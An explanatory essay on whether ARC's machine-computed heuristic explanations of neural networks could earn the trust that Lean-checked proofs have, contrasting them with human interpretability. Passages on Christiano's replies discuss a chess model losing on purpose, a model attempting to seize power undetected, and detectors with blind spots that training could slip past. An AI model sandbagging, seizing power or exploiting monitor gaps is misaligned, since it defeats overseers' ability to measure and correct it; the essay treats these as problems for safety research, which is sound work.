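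At first Gonthier had verified only part of the code, which left open whether the formal description of what the code should do was right. He resolved this by formalising the entire theorem, which took until 2005. A sceptical reader now has to check only the statement of the theorem, because the checker verifies the other 99.8 per cent of the text. People still have to trust the checker, but it has processed many other proofs, so any mistakes in it have had many chances to show. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, adds that mathematicians already rely on tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, so relying on some software is not such a large step.

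Mathematicians now do this with proofs that no human wrote. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of such a shape is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. A cube, which has three dimensions and six sides, has a diameter of three. According to *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026), the conjecture said that the diameter never exceeds a fixed polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and sides. Kalai led an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle it.

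In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the disproof of the conjecture without having looked at it, because Lean has certified it. Understanding the statement that was proved was enough for Huiberts to work out what follows from it. The simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner along the edges of a shape defined by the problem's limits. The disproof shows that even the shortest route can be too long for this form of the method to always be fast. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version which slightly alters the limits is fast, so the disproof implies that this alteration provably helps.

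But a certificate doesn't give mathematicians everything they want from a proof. Experts are planning an online seminar to study the new results. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that correctness alone doesn't make a proof a contribution to mathematics. They cite Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Gonthier found new ones even while formalising a known proof, including what seems to be a new definition of a flat map.

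This is less of a problem for ARC, because a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe to release would be very glad to have an oracle that gave the true probability of catastrophe. It matters more for ARC whether its estimates would deserve as much trust as a Lean certificate.

### An explanation that nothing checks

Machine checking would not take the place of human understanding, at least in the form that ARC currently proposes. A proof checker rejects an argument with a false step, but the matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to detect a false explanation. Even a correct explanation yields only a best estimate, not a guarantee.

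The earlier estimate had to rely on an unchecked claim that a network was the luckiest of 1,000 random ones. We can use a more extreme example from ARC to see how much computation a check would need. Suppose θ is a string of 1,000 binary digits, and each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings selects a different random function. Each function returns 0 or 1 for each of about a million inputs. Nearly all the functions have an average very close to 50 per cent, but with so many of them, the highest average will be roughly 51.8 per cent, which is about 37 standard deviations above 50 per cent.

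Now suppose somebody has chosen exactly that function. If the explanation π includes the claim that θ is the most extreme string, the estimator can calculate the 51.8 per cent figure without running the function. Again, this claim has no short proof, so the only way to check the figure is to run the function on a large share of its inputs.

An estimator that did not assume π was correct would have to assume that the inputs it had not tried were evenly split between 0 and 1. A sampler that makes 1,700 runs will typically be within about 1.2 percentage points of the true average. The first estimator would need about 350,000 runs to do as well, roughly 200 times as many. This ratio grows in proportion to the length of θ, which is why ARC considers verifiable explanations impractical for real networks.

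In the "train and explain" version, the claim about θ would come from a program that tracked how θ was selected. ARC argues that this is enough, because under the principle, estimates should already be accurate on average over training runs. It takes the same view of its main version, where no such program exists and the explanation could come from anywhere. If an explanation is allowed to include the claim that a brute-force search picked an extreme network, ARC sees no reason to forbid the claim that an all-knowing oracle picked one.

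| | Computer-checked proof | Heuristic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What people must understand | The statement and its definitions | The question, and why the method for answering it works |
| What the software does with the argument | Checks every step | Uses it to calculate an estimate |
| What happens if the argument is false | The checker rejects it | The estimate may be wrong, without any warning |
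| What a success would establish | This statement is true | Estimates made in this way are accurate on average |

Mathematicians could still prove that a particular explaining program and estimator are accurate on average, and have Lean check that proof. Gonthier did something similar for the program that approves patterns, but the four colour proof covers every pattern that the program approves, whereas accuracy on average allows some individual estimates to be badly wrong. Lean would have checked the method, not the explanation of a particular network. We would trust each estimate as we trust a reading from a well-tested instrument. Tymoczko's comparison with experiments fits this case better than it fits the four colour theorem.

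It would therefore matter a great deal who produced the explanation. If a company gave a regulator a network and its explanation, the regulator could not tell from the two files whether the company had run the explaining program honestly. One way to find out would be to repeat the training run, which could be extremely expensive.

Sampling would expose some errors. If the function in the example were an ordinary one with an average of 50 per cent, 10,000 runs would make the estimate of 51.8 per cent look very doubtful. But sampling can't check the estimates ARC most wants, which concern very rare catastrophes.

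### What an estimate would report

Suppose ARC solves these problems and its estimates are reliable. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader raised the question of what those estimates would look like in practice by asking Christiano what it would mean to explain a neural network that plays chess.

Christiano answered that the explanation should make it possible to predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. This would require explanations of both players, since the result also depends on the opponent. The explanation should also help people find positions the program handles badly, by identifying what its success depends on so that they can look for cases where that is missing.

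The estimator would not teach anyone chess. It could recover the rules only if somebody asked a precise question whose answer was the rules. Even then, it couldn't explain them to a person, because the process doesn't use human ways of describing things. But if given the rules, it could estimate how often the chess program would attempt an illegal move.

The reader then asked how this would reveal a program that had decided not to play well. Christiano replied that the system would estimate a lower chance of winning in games where the program was not trying, although the word "trying" would never appear in its output. The explanation has to include whatever mechanism makes trying lead to winning, so the estimator can account for that mechanism's absence.

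Suppose the estimate is usually about 90 per cent for a certain kind of position, but falls to 40 per cent when the opponent has a particular name. We would know that something is wrong, but not what. The program might be losing on purpose, or the name might accidentally interfere with its calculations. We could ask more questions, such as whether the program would still lose if it would be punished for losing. A series of good questions might distinguish the two cases, but a person or another program would have to think of them.

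Christiano would treat a model's attempt to seize power in the same way. Developers would use the estimator to find the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. This number should rise sharply when the attempt begins, although the estimator would not identify it as an attempt to seize power.

This doesn't work if the model can take over in a way that an investigation would miss. Christiano suggests asking instead about a hypothetical investigation, in which people shut down every AI system and investigate when the evidence would be most damning. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what developers need. But they would still be far from foolproof, and developers would also need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, as well as the observations themselves. ARC's work on anomaly detection was meant to provide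 this.

### Choosing the question

ARC needs a definition of catastrophe as precise as the definition of winning in chess, because a catastrophe detector is a program. Somebody has to decide what the program should detect, since the estimator can't.

Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* thinks this is a problem for the whole approach. In the commenter's view, alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant, the circumstances and what happens as a result. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one situation and negligent or manipulative in another, even if the model does the same thing in both. Similarly, whether an employee has acted as a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken and how the outcome affects others, none of which are facts about the employee's brain.

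The commenter concludes that we could have a complete account of a model's computation and still not know which parts matter. We could simplify such an account in endless ways. One simplification might keep whatever is needed to predict the next word, while another keeps whatever distinguishes polite answers from rude ones. We would already have to know what good service is to choose a simplification that separates it from bad service.

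This argument is sound against expecting the weights alone to show that a model is aligned, but weaker against ARC's plan, which brings in human purposes through the detector. The detector can look at the instructions and circumstances as well as the output, and it can take a long time. ARC also aims mainly at extreme outcomes, and people who disagree about what makes an assistant helpful can still agree that a doomsday device is a catastrophe. The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about limited properties, such as whether a system read data it should not have or took an irreversible step without asking.

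The objection matters more for harms that are hard to define in advance. For example, a model might gradually make its users dependent on its advice. If nobody included this in the detector, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be low, and it would be correct for the harms the detector covers. A human-readable account of the network would not settle whether such dependence is harmful either, but it might bring the matter to someone's attention.

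### Could people understand networks after all?

ARC gave up on human understanding because it expects the structures inside networks to be too complicated. Other researchers are more hopeful, a view that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the principle of explanatory optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In its strong form, the principle is that people could understand everything important about how a network generalises, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it.

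The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a network's behaviour but which nobody could ever translate into human terms. A network may also use many concepts that people don't have yet but could learn, as students learn the concepts of physics, but these aren't alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability research can't succeed unless alien concepts are rare or unimportant. They give no argument that alien concepts are either, and they leave it to others to make the principle precise and to prove or refute it.

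They also point out that what counts as a good explanation depends on who wants it and why. Steering a model roughly requires a much less detailed account than guaranteeing its safety. They quote Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given level of precision. ARC sets a demanding standard because it wants an account of all the structure that a model has learned.

So both sides could be right. Christiano expects a model with a trillion parameters to need an explanation of about a trillion numbers. Even if a person could understand any part of it with some effort, reading it all at one number per second would take more than 30,000 years. People might understand a network the way they understand the proof of the four colour theorem, where a mathematician can follow the overall plan and any one case but has to leave most cases to a machine.

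*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for the more ambitious goal of understanding models. It compares testing a model from the outside with debugging a program by having it print a few values at a time. Each printout contains little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger displays the program's whole state, and programmers who start to use one often discover that they had been making false assumptions. The essay argues that understanding also helps people judge which future changes would make a safety method fail, whereas someone who fixed a program by changing settings until it worked doesn't know when it will break again.

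Researchers have made progress on small models. In 2022 they explained one simple behaviour of a language model using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, but left out the MLP layers. According to the essay, OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. But OpenAI found these circuits in new models it had trained to have few connections, not in ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project a very ambitious bet and says there is a long way to go before anyone fully understands the most powerful models. The essay says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised for explanations.

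The first reply to the essay argues that people cannot fully understand a model because it contains too much detail about the world for one person to hold in mind. Someone who looked up only the details relevant to a question would still have to examine the rest of the model to be sure that nothing there overturns the answer. Less rigorous arguments can also fail, because networks often contain parts that counteract one another, and when researchers remove one component, others may take over its function.

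This objection is close to ARC's own reason for handing the work to an algorithm, which could in principle examine every part. This approach hasn't yet given ARC a practical advantage. Christiano says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that neither ARC nor the interpretability researchers can fully explain the AlgZoo models, although ARC at least has a fairly precise idea of what is missing.

### What understanding adds

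Understanding a model is useful for more than predicting what it will do, and estimates could replace understanding better in some of those other uses than in others.

Repair is the most promising case for replacing human understanding with machine checking. An engineer who understands a fault can often see how to remove it. With an estimator, developers could train a model to fail less often without knowing what caused the failures. Christiano expects this to work for the chess program that sometimes chooses to play badly. For a network with a trillion parameters, it might well be more practical than having a person redesign a circuit. But the training could lower the estimate without removing the fault, perhaps because the detector has a blind spot. Developers who didn't understand the mechanism would need a second, independent detector without the same blind spot to tell whether the fault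 was gone.

Estimates could also help to predict when a safety method will stop working. Developers could describe a new kind of input and recalculate the failure rate before the model received any real examples. This would be more exact than an engineer's judgement, provided that somebody anticipated the change and could describe it. Otherwise, human understanding has the advantage, because a person who knows what a method depends on may recognise a threat to it as soon as they see it.

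For the same reason, estimates are unlikely to lead people to new questions. When ARC's researchers studied the 432-parameter AlgZoo network by hand, they learned a trick and used it to design a more accurate network. Even a precise estimate of the original network's accuracy would not have revealed that trick. Anomaly detection could flag cases where a model works in an unfamiliar way, but people would still have to find out what was unusual about them. Another AI system might search an explanation for anything surprising and suggest questions, but people would then depend on that system's judgement of what is worth asking.

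Knowledge that carries over from one system to the next is even harder to replace. ARC would run its method again for every new model, and nobody would learn much from the previous explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that as AI systems make more of the world's discoveries, people could end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human has. If explanatory optimism is true, interpretability could let people learn whatever the machines have learned. An explanation that only an estimator can read would not give people that knowledge, even if it made the machines safe.

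Finally, people who are accountable for a decision usually have to give reasons for it. Weatherall and Wolfson describe the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's criterion for proofs, which is that a relevant expert should become convinced by considering each step, without relying on the author's word. An estimate from an unreadable explanation doesn't meet this criterion. A developer could publish the question, the detector and the description of the inputs, and outsiders could criticise all three.

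Suppose a model caused a disaster even though its estimated probability of failure was one in a trillion. Investigators could check whether the detector would have recognised the disaster, and whether the description of the inputs included the one that led to it. They could also run the estimator again on that input alone. If it still gave a tiny probability of failure, they would have strong evidence that the explanation had left something out. But they might not be able to say what was missing, or tell the victims why the model acted as it did.
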